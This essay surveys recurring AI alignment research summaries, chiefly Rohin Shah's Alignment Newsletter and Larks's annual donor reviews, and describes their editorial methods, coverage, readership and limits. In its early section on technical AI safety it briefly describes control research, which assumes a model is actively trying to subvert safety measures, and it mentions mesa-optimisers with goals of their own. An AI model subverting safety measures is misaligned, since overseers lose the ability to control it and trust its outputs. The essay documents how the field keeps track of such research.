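# Alignment newsletters and annual reviews: how AI safety research has kept track of itself

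## What are recurring research summaries, and why did AI alignment need them?

A recurring research summary is a newsletter or review in which each issue covers the research a field has produced since the last one. AI alignment has had several since 2016. The main ones are the Alignment Newsletter, the annual reviews by a writer who uses the name Larks, the ML Safety Newsletter, and the shallow reviews of technical AI safety. Together they total about 200 issues. Some of their authors wrote for researchers trying to keep up, others for donors choosing whom to fund. People have also made the larger claim that a series of such summaries can serve as a field's memory and keep its members from repeating one another's work.

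AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the aims that their developers or users intend. Systems can fall short of those aims in mundane ways. Dan Hendrycks's *[MLSN #1]: ICLR Safety Paper Roundup* (2021) describes a test of truthfulness on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, scored 17% worse than a model with 125 million. Developers had trained these models to predict the next word of human writing, which contains many misconceptions.

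Technical AI safety covers technical work meant to stop AI systems from causing large unintended harm. It includes alignment and other lines of work, such as "control". In control research, as *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* describes it, researchers assume that a model is actively trying to subvert safety measures and look for ways to get useful work out of it anyway. Policy and governance usually count as separate subjects.

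Authors differ, however, on what to include. Gavin Leech wanted to list only alignment work in *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023), but widened the heading to safety because the narrower one would have excluded most of what people were doing, including tests of what models can do. Leech left governance out. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) reports that a data-driven survey by Kirchner and colleagues found five clusters in the alignment literature, including governance. Two summaries can therefore cover quite different papers even if each is complete by its own definition.

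### Where alignment research appears

Most machine-learning research first appears as a preprint, a manuscript that researchers post on the public server arXiv without waiting for peer review. Many preprints later become papers at peer-reviewed conferences such as ICLR and NeurIPS. Alignment researchers use both channels, but they also post arguments, partial results and research plans on LessWrong, a discussion site, and on the Alignment Forum, a linked site for technical posts. The Forum's builders thought researchers would get faster and more thorough reviews on an online forum than through a new conference or journal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also publish results on their own blogs and in technical reports.

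Some work never becomes public, because researchers share it only in Google Docs or Discord chats, or hold it back on purpose. Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland noted in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022) that the company Conjecture had a written policy on ideas that might speed up AI capabilities.

An index of journals would catch little of this work, which is hard to cover even in a purpose-built bibliography. In 2020 Riedel and Deibel published a database of research on the safety of "transformative" AI. They attempted full coverage only for traditionally formatted work from 2016 to 2020 by organisations with a significant safety focus, which came to about 360 items. They also listed about 570 items from outside those limits, including older work and less traditional formats, but did not claim to cover these completely. More than half of the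 database therefore lay outside the part of the field that is easiest to index. The ratio of informal to formal research can't be worked out from these counts, because the 570 include old papers as well as informal ones.

Relevant work can also be described in other terms. Leech did not seek out the "notable amount" by academics and ordinary laboratories who do not present their work as alignment. Sometimes an alignment term appears in one account of the work but not in another. Cohen and colleagues wrote *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) about a recognised alignment worry, that a trained model might contain a second optimiser with goals of its own (a mesa-optimiser). They explained this clearly on the Alignment Forum, but the paper never uses the word "mesa-optimiser", so a search for that term would find the post and miss the paper.

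Readers also need to know which work is good. According to *An alignment journal features and policies* (2026), workshops have poor quality filters and offer no formal publication. Preprints, technical reports and forum posts spread very fast, and a few attract deep scrutiny, but most get no thorough expert review. The people making these criticisms were founding a journal, so they had a reason to emphasize the failings of other outlets. Still, their complaint about uneven review is plausible, because experts comment only when they choose to and get no academic credit for it. Ten years after Larks's first review, the founders proposed in *An alignment journal coming soon* (2026) to pay reviewers, name them, and have them write a synthesis of the paper as its abstract. The journal now has a senior editorial board that includes Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, according to *The Alignment Journal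 organization personnel and scope* (2026).

During those ten years, anyone who wanted to know what the field was doing had to read everything or rely on someone who had. Preprints cause problems for readers throughout machine learning, but alignment also had a large informal literature, a shifting vocabulary, and, in Leech's phrase, "nearly no ratchet", meaning that almost nothing preserved each year's knowledge for the next.

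### Digests, annual reviews and one-off surveys

In *Newsletters* on LessWrong, Multicore and Shah (2020) define a newsletter as collected summaries of recent events, posts and academic papers. A survey, by contrast, covers a subject as it stands when the author writes, and the author has no obligation to update it. *AI Alignment* (2023), a long academic survey, is organised by topic, with chapters on learning from feedback and on assurance (roughly, checking that a system is safe). It suits a student who wants to learn the subject. Larsen and Lifland's survey, written in about 75 hours, goes organisation by organisation. They complained that no good source explained who was doing what in technical alignment, and why. They listed Larks's reviews among earlier overviews, so they presumably thought those reviews served a different purpose.

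A survey of who is working on what can go out of date within about a year. Larsen and Lifland's 2022 survey listed Redwood Research, a small laboratory, as working on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and adversarial training (training a model on inputs chosen to make it fail). Leech's 2023 review listed it as working on control and on detecting tampered measurements, and described an earlier Redwood project on harmlessness as defunct. Leech wrote that the live lines of work across the field had "changed completely" in five years.

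Recurring summaries differ mostly in how soon they cover new research. The writer of a weekly digest covers a paper while it is new and must judge it before anyone has tried to build on it. An annual reviewer can compare a year's papers and notice which projects have gone quiet, but reports some results eleven months late. Readers can use the two together. Rohin Shah, who founded the Alignment Newsletter, suggested in 2019 that a reader short of time could pick out a year's most interesting papers from Larks's review and then look up the newsletter's summaries of them.

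| Publication | Author | Years | Frequency | Unit of entry | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Newsletter | Rohin Shah, with contributors | 2018–2022 | Weekly, with gaps | A paper or post | Alignment researchers |
| AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison | Larks | 2016–2021 | Annual | An organisation, with its papers and finances | Donors |
| ML Safety Newsletter | Dan Hendrycks, later with others at the Center for AI Safety | Since 2021 | Monthly by plan, irregular in practice | A paper | Machine-learning researchers |
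| Shallow reviews of technical AI safety | Gavin Leech and colleagues at Arb Research | Since 2023 | Annual | A research agenda | Researchers, including newcomers |

Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* archive (2018) runs from issue 1, on 9 April 2018, to issue 173. Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* dates the audio version of issue 173 to 21 July 2022. Reletter's *ML Safety Newsletter* page, an entry in a directory of newsletters, listed 18 issues after roughly five years. A monthly newsletter would have published nearly 60 in that time.

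Research summaries organise their entries differently, which affects what a reader can look up. In the Alignment Newsletter, each paper on weak-to-strong generalization, the idea of using weaker models to supervise stronger ones, would get its own summary. Larks would have put each paper under the organisation that produced it, next to that organisation's budget. The shallow reviews group the papers as one research agenda, a line of work that shares methods, aims or people across several papers. The agenda's entry in the website version of *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* has a one-sentence description, an account of how the work is supposed to help, some names, a list of papers, and an estimate that between 2 and 20 full-time equivalents (FTEs) work on it. That tenfold range suggests that the size of such a group is known only roughly.

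### The organisations behind the research and the summaries

A handful of institutions come up repeatedly, some as subjects of the summaries and some as their publishers or funders.

Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. Rohin Shah was a PhD student there, and CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) describes the newsletter as a project the group incubated during 2018.

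The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which Hendrycks directs, tries to interest the wider machine-learning community in catastrophic risks from AI. CAIS had replaced Hendrycks as the named writer of the ML Safety Newsletter by its eighth issue, *MLSN 8 mechanistic interpretability using law to inform AI*. CAIS also publishes the similarly named *AI Safety Newsletter*, which requires no technical background and had reached issue 86 by 24 November 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). On that newsletter's site, CAIS refers readers who want "highly technical safety news" to the ML Safety Newsletter.

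The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked for years on the mathematics of goals and agency. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, studied AI among other threats to human survival until it closed in 2024.

Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, paid for the 2025 shallow review. Leech's 2023 review lists it as a funder of Redwood and CAIS. Arb Research, the firm that produces the shallow reviews, has thus taken money from a funder of groups it describes, which is hard to avoid in such a small field.

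### What a record needs in order to serve as memory

Someone who comes to a problem years later should be able to learn from the record whether anyone has tried it and how it went. That depends on the record's coverage and continuity, some judgement of quality, and how easily a reader can find an item again.

Coverage is the share of the relevant work in a period that a summary records. It is hard to measure because someone first has to decide which work was relevant and then count it. In May 2026, The Guardrail, a weekly digest of AI safety research, reported selecting ten papers from 2,591 reviewed. That is a selection rate of about 0.4%, but it does not measure coverage, because many of the reviewed papers may have had little to do with safety and the count excludes papers outside the search.

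A complete list of papers doesn't show readers which ones deserve attention, so a useful record also needs judgement. Larsen and Lifland, for example, explain Russell's approach, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in their entry on CHAI. They describe it as a game in which a human and a machine both try to maximise the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward is, which gives the machine a reason to defer. Larsen objects that the hard part is getting a system built by deep learning, today's dominant method, to try to maximise the human's reward in the first place. Larsen put the chance that deep learning will be what leads to human-level general AI at about 95%, so readers who doubt that estimate know which part of the verdict to discount.

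Relying more on a writer's judgement can reduce how much of the field a newsletter covers. In his *Alignment Newsletter three year retrospective* (2021), Shah reported that he had become more selective as his own views settled, and warned that the newsletter had become a weaker guide to the field as a whole.

Publishing research doesn't make it easy to find later. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes being new to the field and having no clear way to find the papers relevant to a given project. The solution was a database of short encodings of each paper, small enough for an AI model to go through them all and pick out the papers worth reading. Leech had dealt with the same need more crudely in 2023, by making the review "unreadably long" so that people would search it with Ctrl-F instead of reading it.

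Continuity means keeping the record going at a steady enough pace that readers can learn something from a missing item. In 2021, nearly three years into his newsletter, Shah was puzzled that he had reached only issue 145, when a weekly would have reached 157. The newsletter had gone fortnightly in the summer of 2019, which he didn't remember. Twelve missing issues did little damage, since a summary can appear a week late. A longer gap does more harm because projects often end without an announcement, and only a writer who is still following them will notice. The 2025 shallow review has a heading for organisations with no public output that year and another, "Graveyard", for work known to be inactive.

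## How did the Alignment Newsletter work?

The Alignment Newsletter grew out of a proposal at a CHAI seminar in early 2018 that members of the research group take turns finding new papers and sending them to one another. Rohin Shah already collected and summarised papers for his own notes, so he offered to do the whole job. To save his colleagues more time, he briefly summarised each item and told them in what circumstances they should read the original.

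Shah ran the newsletter inside CHAI for just under two months. By the fourth internal issue, he had realised that he couldn't summarise everything he found, so he began sending some items as links without summaries. He also sorted more of the items into categories. The first public issue, on 9 April 2018, went to Shah and one test recipient. He then announced the newsletter, and the second public issue went to 141 people.

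Shah kept the trial private because he thought people had limited willingness to try new things. If a few alignment newsletters had already started and failed, he reasoned, readers would have expected his to fail too and wouldn't have subscribed. Partly for that reason, he committed to publishing for at least six months, as long as most other people still found the newsletter valuable. By April 2019 he had changed this to a rolling three-month commitment. If he decided to stop, he would keep publishing for three more months while he worked out what should happen next.

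Under this commitment, readers could expect the newsletter to still exist in three months, but issues could be late. Shah fell more than a week behind in early 2019 and declined to call it a mistake, because he wanted to be able to put more urgent work first. By 2022 the delays had grown so long that he titled issue 172 "Sorry for the long hiatus!"

### From a new paper to an email

Shah found papers through other newsletters, blogs, Twitter and Arxiv Sanity, a site for filtering new preprints. Arxiv Sanity was his main source of academic work until early 2019, when it more or less stopped working for him. Twitter was also showing him more attention-grabbing posts and less research. He asked his readers for other ways to find papers, and said that if the trouble continued he might summarise academic papers that interested him instead of the newest ones.

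Once Shah had found an article, he could decide in about five minutes whether to include it, and he thought these decisions were fairly accurate. Reading and summarising took far longer. In May 2021 he said he had been requiring an article to present a new idea that the newsletter had not already covered, with decent evidence that the idea was true, useful or worth considering. He also looked for a plausible way an alignment researcher might use it. General progress in machine learning could qualify, because researchers need a good picture of how AI is developing. Replications usually weren't new enough, though he would consider sending one if he had doubted the original result.

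That rule makes sense for a newsletter but works less well for a permanent record. Someone who finds an old result in the archive would like to know whether anyone has confirmed it since, and Shah's rule left out most of the papers where they could have found out.

He then wrote a summary, which contained things the paper's authors would agree with, and a separate opinion, which contained what Shah believed, whether or not they agreed. If he thought a minor claim in the paper was wrong, he usually left it out of the summary. If the claim was central, he kept it and normally gave his objection in the opinion. So readers could expect a summary to leave out Shah's objections, but they couldn't assume it included all the paper's claims.

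Authors could often comment on the draft. Most were happy with it overall and had a few nitpicks. Shah also posted some drafts publicly, labelled as planned summaries, in the comments under the work they described. A reader had asked in 2019 for a chance to correct drafts before they went out to email subscribers.

Shah said the opinions were probably the newsletter's key feature. He argued that authors write up ideas they already think are important, and that many papers are written more to look impressive than to convey facts, so a researcher who wasn't involved in the work can help others judge how much it matters. He recognized that this didn't help with his own research, and had no easy solution. Issue 149, for example, includes a paper he co-wrote on inferring what people want from the state they have left the world in. He disclosed his authorship in the summary, and no opinion follows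 it.

The finished text went into a spreadsheet, the summary database. Shah had built a private version before the first public issue to replace a Google Doc of his reading. He had also written a script that generated the email from the spreadsheet. The script gave an error if an entry had an opinion but no summary, or if the summariser's name was not on a short list. It also produced two versions of each issue, one for the public and one for CHAI, and removed any strong criticism from the public one.

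Because he had written the script himself, he could change it easily. When a second writer joined, he added a column for the summariser's name and altered a few lines of code. Later he added a tag that found an earlier entry and linked to it, so he no longer had to copy links by hand. These cross-references appear throughout the later issues, so a reader who meets an unfamiliar idea can often go back to the issue that explained it.

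According to Shah's *Call for contributors to the Alignment Newsletter* (2019), it took about half an hour per issue to turn the text into a newsletter, send it out for proofreading, fix typos and update the database.

### The spreadsheet and its changelog

Most readers knew Shah for his weekly paper summaries, but he asked them to think of him as "the guy who maintains a giant spreadsheet of alignment-related papers" and who also sent out a weekly changelog. In this description, the emails were lists of what he had added to the spreadsheet.

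He suggested three ways to use it. Someone starting a literature review could go to the relevant category and use the summaries to choose which papers to read in full. Someone who found an interesting paper could search for its title to read the newsletter's comments on it. Someone looking for a concept could search for related words. He thought this last use worked best for ideas from outside academia, since people could already use Google Scholar to find academic ones.

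Shah consulted the spreadsheet a couple of times a week, often to remind himself what he had thought of a paper he had read long before. This is direct evidence that it helped one person remember the literature, but he pointed out that he was the person best placed to use it. The categories made intuitive sense to him because he had invented them, and he had read nearly everything in the spreadsheet. In 2021 he still recommended it to busy readers, who could skip the weekly email and look papers up as they needed them.

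Shah wanted the spreadsheet to be a fairly comprehensive database of AI safety literature, but conceded in 2019 that it wasn't. It had no systematic record of work from before 2018 and covered some subjects thinly. One reader suggested that an exhaustive public database would be very valuable, and wondered whether a company such as DeepMind or OpenAI already kept one privately. Shah was 95% confident that nobody did. He agreed that such a database would be very valuable, but thought a full-time researcher like himself would do more good by doing research. As a compromise, he kept adding links to the spreadsheet even when he had no time to write summaries.

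An app called AI Safety Papers later combined the newsletter's summaries with the bibliography that Riedel and Deibel had compiled. Shah believed that the app included every article in the newsletter up to a certain date, and recommended it as an alternative way to search. He also asked the developer to link each summary to its original issue, partly because he had written the summaries to be read as part of an issue, and some mentioned "the previous summary" and made no sense alone.

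### Inside issue 105

Issue 105, from mid-2020, has two highlights at the top, followed by six items on technical AI alignment and one on strategy and policy. Shah divided the technical items into agent foundations (the theory of what agents and goals are), learning human intent, preventing bad behaviour, forecasting and a miscellaneous category. Shah wrote seven of the nine summaries, and contributors named Nicholas and Zach wrote one each.

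The first highlight is Nicholas's summary of David Roodman's analysis of economic growth since 10,000 BCE. The time the world economy takes to double has been getting shorter, rather than staying constant as it would under exponential growth, and a power law fits the data better. Extended forward, that curve reaches infinity around 2047. Roodman then built a model with random variation and tested how surprising each period's growth would have looked to someone who knew only the earlier data. Growth during the industrial revolution came out above the 90th percentile, and growth over the past 30 years came out around the 25th. Nicholas also notes a weakness in the model, which is that its predictions miss in the same direction for long stretches, and a good model's should not.

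Two differing opinions follow. Nicholas was confused about what to conclude, because a plain exponential fits the past 70 years quite well and it's unclear which trend should guide a forecast. Shah concluded that explosive growth, though it sounded crazy at first, was plausible but would hit some limit before reaching infinity.

The second highlight is an essay by Alex Flint on what it means for something to optimise. Flint says an optimising system tends to move towards a set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it along the way. Shah illustrates this with gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, which adjusts a model's parameters step by step to reduce its errors. If someone changes the parameters halfway through, the procedure will probably still reach a good result. A bottle cap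 doesn't meet the definition, because it keeps water in a full bottle but won't fill an empty one. In the opinion, Shah compares Flint's definition with an argument he had made himself in issue 35, links to that issue, and calls the definition the best attempt he has seen.

The entries lower down are shorter. One covers a method for discouraging an AI system from causing side effects while it pursues a task and reports that the method also made learning faster, for reasons the authors didn't know. Neither that entry nor the last one, on a policy paper, has an opinion attached.

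In the opinion he wrote for an entry on forecasting, Shah argued that claims about what neural networks can never do are almost always false, because recurrent neural networks are Turing-complete, meaning they can in principle carry out any computation. A reader replied on LessWrong that this can't be true of a network whose numbers have a fixed, finite precision, since it has only finitely many states. The reader shared Shah's general intuition, so the correction did little to weaken his conclusion. But it appeared in the comments under the web version, where people who read the newsletter by email were unlikely to see it.

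### Who read it, and what it cost

On 5 April 2019 the newsletter had 889 subscribers. Two years later it had 2,443, and by March 2022 Shah's list had passed 2,600.

| | April 2019 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
| Share who opened a typical issue | Just over 50% | About 39% |
| Opens per issue | About 450 | About 950 |
| Share who clicked a link | 10–15% | About 4% |

Judging by the click rates, roughly 90 to 130 people followed a link from a typical issue to an original paper in 2019, and about 100 did in 2021, although the readership had nearly tripled. This didn't worry Shah, because by then he was summarising fewer items and explaining them more fully, so readers had fewer links to click and less need to click them. Email statistics are also imperfect. Early in the pandemic, his open rate alternated between under 20% and over 40%, and he never found out why.

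Some of the early growth came from recommendations. A tweet by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage in July 2018 preceded a jump of 112 subscribers in one week. Rosie Campbell, who worked with Shah at CHAI, praised the newsletter's "thoughtful opinions" in *Ai Newsletters* (2018) and pointed readers short of time to the highlights. Another 36 people subscribed that week. Shah didn't publicize the newsletter himself after the first announcement, because he thought it was too technical and relied on too many insiders' assumptions for the people publicity would reach.

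He didn't know who most of his readers were. In 2019 he estimated that people working on AI safety would make up only 100 to 200 of his 889 subscribers, even if nearly all of them had signed up. He picked 25 subscribers at random and looked them up. Six were researchers with no obvious public interest in the subject, and he couldn't easily find five others. Only six belonged to the existential risk community or were AI researchers sympathetic to it. The sample is small, but it fits his guess that he was writing for specialists and also reaching many other people.

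Each issue of the newsletter took 15 to 20 hours in 2019, and Shah did most of the work. He spent 700 to 800 hours on it over the first year, including 300 to 400 that he would not have spent otherwise. He compared that to the combined time he had put into two of his research projects, including the resulting papers and talks.

Shah distinguished the total hours he spent on the newsletter from the extra hours it added to the reading he would have done anyway. At the start, when he was still learning the field and wanted to read a lot of papers, the newsletter took only four or five extra hours a week. A year later he was less keen to read so much, and the extra time had risen to between eight and ten hours, although his total time per issue had stayed about the same.

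### Volunteers, then paid contributors

Richard Ngo began contributing summaries in September 2018. Dan Hendrycks joined soon afterwards and wrote about robustness and uncertainty, three years before starting the ML Safety Newsletter. Together they added two to five hours of work a week, and Shah used the help to make the newsletter more detailed.

Meanwhile the literature was growing, especially after the launch of the Alignment Forum. In April 2019 Shah considered paying people to summarise it, or letting anyone submit summaries while he wrote the opinions. He decided it was better to cover a smaller share of the work. When a reader suggested that editing the newsletter could become a full-time job, he replied that this would roughly double its length and people wouldn't read most of it.

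By August, when the newsletter was coming out every two weeks, Shah had changed his mind about recruiting. He had a backlog of over 100 articles that he probably would have liked to send out. He advertised for writers who were likely to contribute at least 20 summaries, including four in the first month. Specialists in a neglected topic, such as formal verification (proving mathematically that a program behaves as intended), could instead commit to covering it for six months. Applicants wrote a sample summary and opinion, which he expected to take one to four hours in total. He thought he could probably get a grant to pay the writers, but worried that the paperwork might take as much time as they saved him.

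He also wanted help because he had developed "idiosyncratic beliefs" and was getting worse at interpreting other people's posts from their point of view. He said he would now do worse on an Ideological Turing Test, in which a person tries to state an opponent's position so well that its supporters can't tell the person disagrees with them. He hoped more writers would bring more diverse opinions.

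In September 2019 CHAI announced that the newsletter had eight active summarisers, all of whom could choose to be paid. Georg Arndt had taken over as publisher, and the team had standardised its processes. Weekly publication resumed, Shah spent less time on each issue, and training the new writers was easier than he had expected.

By April 2021 the newsletter nominally had nine contributors besides Shah, but more than half had stopped writing and the rest wrote only occasionally. Most had produced a fair number of good summaries before drifting away. Shah considered the contributor scheme a success but chose not to renew it, which would have meant recruiting periodically. He no longer needed as many summaries, because he now wanted to write a newsletter about his own views. This change solved the workload problem, but it also meant giving up on the diversity of opinion he had hoped for in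 2019.

### Why the opinions were mild

The public newsletter contained no strong criticism of any particular piece of research. Shah had decided on this before the launch, mainly because he distrusted his first reactions. If he had a negative impression of a paper, he thought there was about a 90% chance that talking to its authors would improve his opinion. He thought any outside summariser should expect the same, because authors know more about why their approach might work than they manage to write down. He also wanted to give a fair hearing to views he disagreed with, and to avoid alienating people.

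Shah acknowledged the drawbacks. A writer who holds back some of what he believes is more likely to leave a false impression, and disagreement is one of the main ways a field makes progress. More arguments would probably have attracted more readers, too. Shah answered that people could argue on the Alignment Forum, in private conversation, or in the version of the newsletter that only CHAI received.

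This policy is reasonable for a weekly email, but it makes the database harder to use for finding out whether an approach is worth trying. Shah's strongest doubts about the approach, if he had any, would have been in the CHAI version, so a mild opinion in the public version could mean either that he liked the work or that he was being polite. One reader, who thought the policy sensible, noticed that they rarely felt an urgent need to correct anything because the newsletter contained so few harsh judgements.

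### From notices to explanations

At first, Shah wanted to help researchers decide what to read. Many early entries gave the problem a paper addressed and its findings, but not how it reached them. He later called these entries "advertisements". In one of the first issues, he praised a post about the ideas of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, admitted that his summary didn't capture all of its important points, and told people to read it.

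Over time he wrote more of what he called "explanations", which gave the key insight behind a result, with examples and definitions, so readers could learn it without reading the paper. He later wished he had studied other newsletters before starting, because he might have seen the value of opinions and detailed summaries from the outset by reading Import AI, a general newsletter about AI research.

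An entry in issue 149 shows the later style. It covers a paper about robots that have learned one task and need further training for another. Shah asks the reader to imagine a robot that walks past people on their right, when its owner wants it to pass on their left. If the owner can only nudge its path a little at a time, the path must at some point go straight through the person. The paper claims that retraining a neural network can get stuck in the same way, because training also works by small nudges. The proposed solution is to remove the penalty for collisions in a simulation, let the robot learn to cross over, and then gradually bring the penalty back. In his opinion on the paper, Shah questions whether the analogy holds for large networks, since a network that had considered both sides and "chosen" the right might need only a tiny change to choose the left.

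Some topics got a whole issue. In the archive Shah kept on LessWrong, issue 121 covers a method of forecasting advanced AI by comparing it with the computation done in brains and in evolution, and issue 127 covers a mathematical way of dividing the world into an agent and its environment. The first issues had only a number and a date in their titles, but from issue 54, in spring 2019, nearly every title named a subject.

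Readers rated these long treatments lowest of all the newsletter's features when Shah surveyed them in 2021. On a five-point scale they averaged 3.88, against 4.27 for ordinary summaries and 4.47 for the newsletter as a whole. Shah was surprised, because people had told him unprompted how much they liked the long ones, and he planned to write somewhat fewer. Only 66 people responded, however, and people working in the field were more likely to answer than other subscribers. The scores therefore reflect specialists' preferences better than those of the other two thousand or so readers.

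As entries got longer, the newsletter had room for fewer of them, even as the amount of alignment research grew. Shah wrote that other researchers would probably pick quite a different set of papers. The views that guided his own choice had settled soon after the newsletter's first anniversary. In 2021 he still agreed with most of what he had said in a conversation from August 2019, but he doubted that he would have agreed with anything he said in August 2018 even a year later.

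He therefore warned readers not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of people's work, partly because he selected papers for how well they fitted his views. He was also often wrong about a paper's importance by his own standards, so even someone who deferred to him completely would judge work poorly by relying on the newsletter. And he chose highlights by whether most technical alignment researchers would benefit from reading them, not by how much good the work does. A paper full of practical tips for training systems on human feedback could be very valuable and still not be a highlight, since many researchers don't work with such systems. The warning matters most for anyone who wants to measure a group's output by counting its appearances in the database.

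### The worry about information cascades

Shah believed in 2019 that nearly everyone in the field read his newsletter. That raised the possibility of an information cascade, in which people adopt a belief because others hold it, and each new believer makes it look better supported than it is. If a hundred researchers accepted a claim from the newsletter, each could mistake the others' agreement for independent confirmation, when all of them got it from Shah.

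He thought about this before going public, and it was one of his reasons for avoiding harsh criticism, but on the whole he wasn't very worried. The newsletter covered so much that he expected some readers to forget any given idea, so he thought only big ideas that he repeated often could spread widely through it. His best example of such an idea was his opposition to what he called the Bostrom/Yudkowsky paradigm, after Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings had shaped much of the early thinking about AI risk. But that paradigm was still common among researchers after a year of the newsletter. He also doubted that experienced researchers would adopt a big idea solely because others believed it, though he allowed that they might give others' beliefs too much weight.

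A reader agreed that the risk was low, but for a different reason. The newsletter labelled Shah's opinions as his own and kept them separate from the authors' claims, which the reader thought should discourage uncritical agreement. Shah was not fully convinced. He replied that many people believe what journalists write even though they know they are reading a journalist. He was concerned about researchers reading about areas outside their own, where they are less able to spot a mistake. The reader also suggested printing two people's opinions on the same paper, as issue 105 did a year later with Roodman's study of growth.

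Shah's evidence only partly supports his reply. It shows that one year of newsletters hadn't overturned a well-known view that many researchers had already thought about. It has little bearing on smaller claims, such as whether a particular training method works, which readers in other specialties have little reason to check. Nobody seems to have measured how often such claims spread.

The newsletter also changed after Shah made his argument about cascades. By 2021 he was choosing papers by his own view of alignment, most of the other writers had left, and his summaries were full enough that readers could skip the originals. Each change makes a cascade somewhat easier, and the first weakens the claim that there was too much varied content for one outlook to dominate. Shah wrote that year that he still stood by his earlier discussion of the newsletter's impact, which included this argument,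 but he did not revisit it in light of the changes.

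## How did the annual reviews judge research for donors?

Larks wrote the annual reviews because he thought donors needed an evaluation of people's work. Shah warned his readers not to treat the Alignment Newsletter as one. Each December from 2016 to 2021, Larks went through what organisations working on AI risk had published that year, compared it with their spending, and decided where to send his own donation. He had a background in institutional investment and likened the job to a securities analyst's. He also modelled the reviews on GiveWell, which compares global health charities.

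Nobody else seemed to be comparing AI risk charities in 2016. The Open Philanthropy Project had reviewed MIRI but hadn't compared it with other places to donate. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at FHI, had explained why he was donating to MIRI. Larks thought it would have been inappropriate for Cotton-Barratt to donate to his own employer, so donors could learn little from his choice about whether MIRI or FHI was better.

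Larks relied on his own judgement, and told readers so, because nobody can observe how much a paper reduces the risk of a catastrophe. He had no measure like GiveWell's estimates of how many years of life a charity adds, or the profits an analyst can look up for a company.

### Six editions

Larks's 2016 review covered 14 organisations, some in a sentence or two. By 2021 he had entries for 31, including eight grant-makers and support groups. The coverage didn't grow every year. In 2017 FHI asked him to leave it out, so he mentioned a few of its publications but did not assess it as a place to donate, though he thought it would have been a strong candidate.

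From 2018 he advised readers to go straight to the sections they needed. By 2019 he was also tagging each paper by topic, so that readers could search the page for, say, every paper on forecasting. He chose the tags informally and changed them between years. By 2021 he had dropped the 2019 tag for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and added one for interpretability. In 2021 he used both "NearTerm" and "ShortTerm". The tags helped within one review, but someone tracing a topic across several years would miss papers by searching for a single tag.

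Each review covered December through November, which let Larks publish while people were deciding on their end-of-year donations. Anthropic's first publication missed the 2021 cutoff by one day. Larks postponed it to the next review, but the 2021 review was the last in the series, so the paper never got an entry.

He did this around a full-time job. In 2021 he advertised for a research assistant, because he was spending more time collecting scattered information and less on analysis. Some of the collecting should have been unnecessary, and he was repeatedly shocked to find that organisations hadn't put their own useful research on their websites.

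### Output against budget

Most papers had several authors, often from different organisations, so Larks first had to decide who deserved the credit. In 2016 he gave the most weight to the first author, who in most fields does most of the work. If an author belonged to both a university and an organisation working on existential risk, Larks credited the existential risk organisation.

He then asked what the paper added and whether someone with no interest in safety would have written it anyway. He called the second test replaceability, and MIRI did very well on it because hardly anyone else would have produced its mathematics of agents and goals. By contrast, he expected ordinary companies to solve many of the safety problems of self-driving cars. He valued technical papers above strategy papers, partly because new theorems can build on earlier work, whereas a new introduction to the field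 often just replaces the last one.

Sorting papers by organisation made it easy to miss work whose affiliation was unclear. A reader pointed out that Larks had not mentioned infra-Bayesianism in his 2020 or 2021 reviews. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how an agent should reason when none of its hypotheses fully describes the world, and MIRI had named it among its most interesting public work of 2020. Larks replied that on reflection it did seem to be affiliated with MIRI, and that he might add it if he had time.

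After judging an organisation's papers, Larks compared them with its spending, but he never turned the comparison into a score. Sometimes budgets differed enough to matter without one. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small group that studies several kinds of disaster, spent about $117,000 in 2017, which Larks called shockingly low for the amount it produced. MIRI spent about 16 times as much that year.

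Comparing output with budget gives an average, as Larks recognised, but a donor wants to know what the next dollar will do. An organisation could have an excellent average and no good use for more money. When Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI, it tried to estimate the effect of new donations by asking to see papers by recent hires, since the money would presumably pay for more people like them. Larks objected that productive new staff can hide a decline among the founders, much as analysts worry that companies buy growth to hide weakness in their main business. His objection explains why a donor should look at the whole organisation, but not how to estimate what an additional donation would achieve.

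### What a critical entry looked like

Larks usually gave a paper one paragraph. He explained the main idea, often added a doubt or something he hadn't understood, and sometimes ended by calling the paper excellent.

In 2021 Larks reviewed a post by Andrew Critch of CHAI about futures in which companies run by AI compete so hard that systems that would otherwise have been aligned cause human extinction. Larks objected that, in standard economic theory, competition strong enough to force every company to be as efficient as possible is very good for customers. Such companies couldn't afford elaborate defences, and antagonising the rich human population they served would be an expensive mistake. He then tried to repair Critch's argument by supposing that the companies were exploiting insecure property rights, and remarked that the solution to AI alignment would then be carbon taxes.

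Larks could be just as specific in his doubts about experiments. A 2019 paper by Kenton and colleagues tested whether learning systems would avoid catastrophes in environments they had not seen in training. Larks noticed that the hazard was lava in both training and testing, and that the penalty for touching it in training was only one point. The systems might have learned that lava didn't matter much. A donor who read only the paper's conclusion would have had no reason to suspect this.

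Larks was equally direct about funders. Open Philanthropy ran a fellowship that funded AI PhD students interested in the technology's long-term effects. Larks looked up the 2018 and 2019 fellows and scanned the abstracts of their publications since. Over half had published nothing relevant to AI safety from 2019 to 2021, and only two had co-written a paper he considered highly relevant. When Open Philanthropy told him that the fellowship was partly meant to build a community, he replied that he saw little evidence of the fellows working together.

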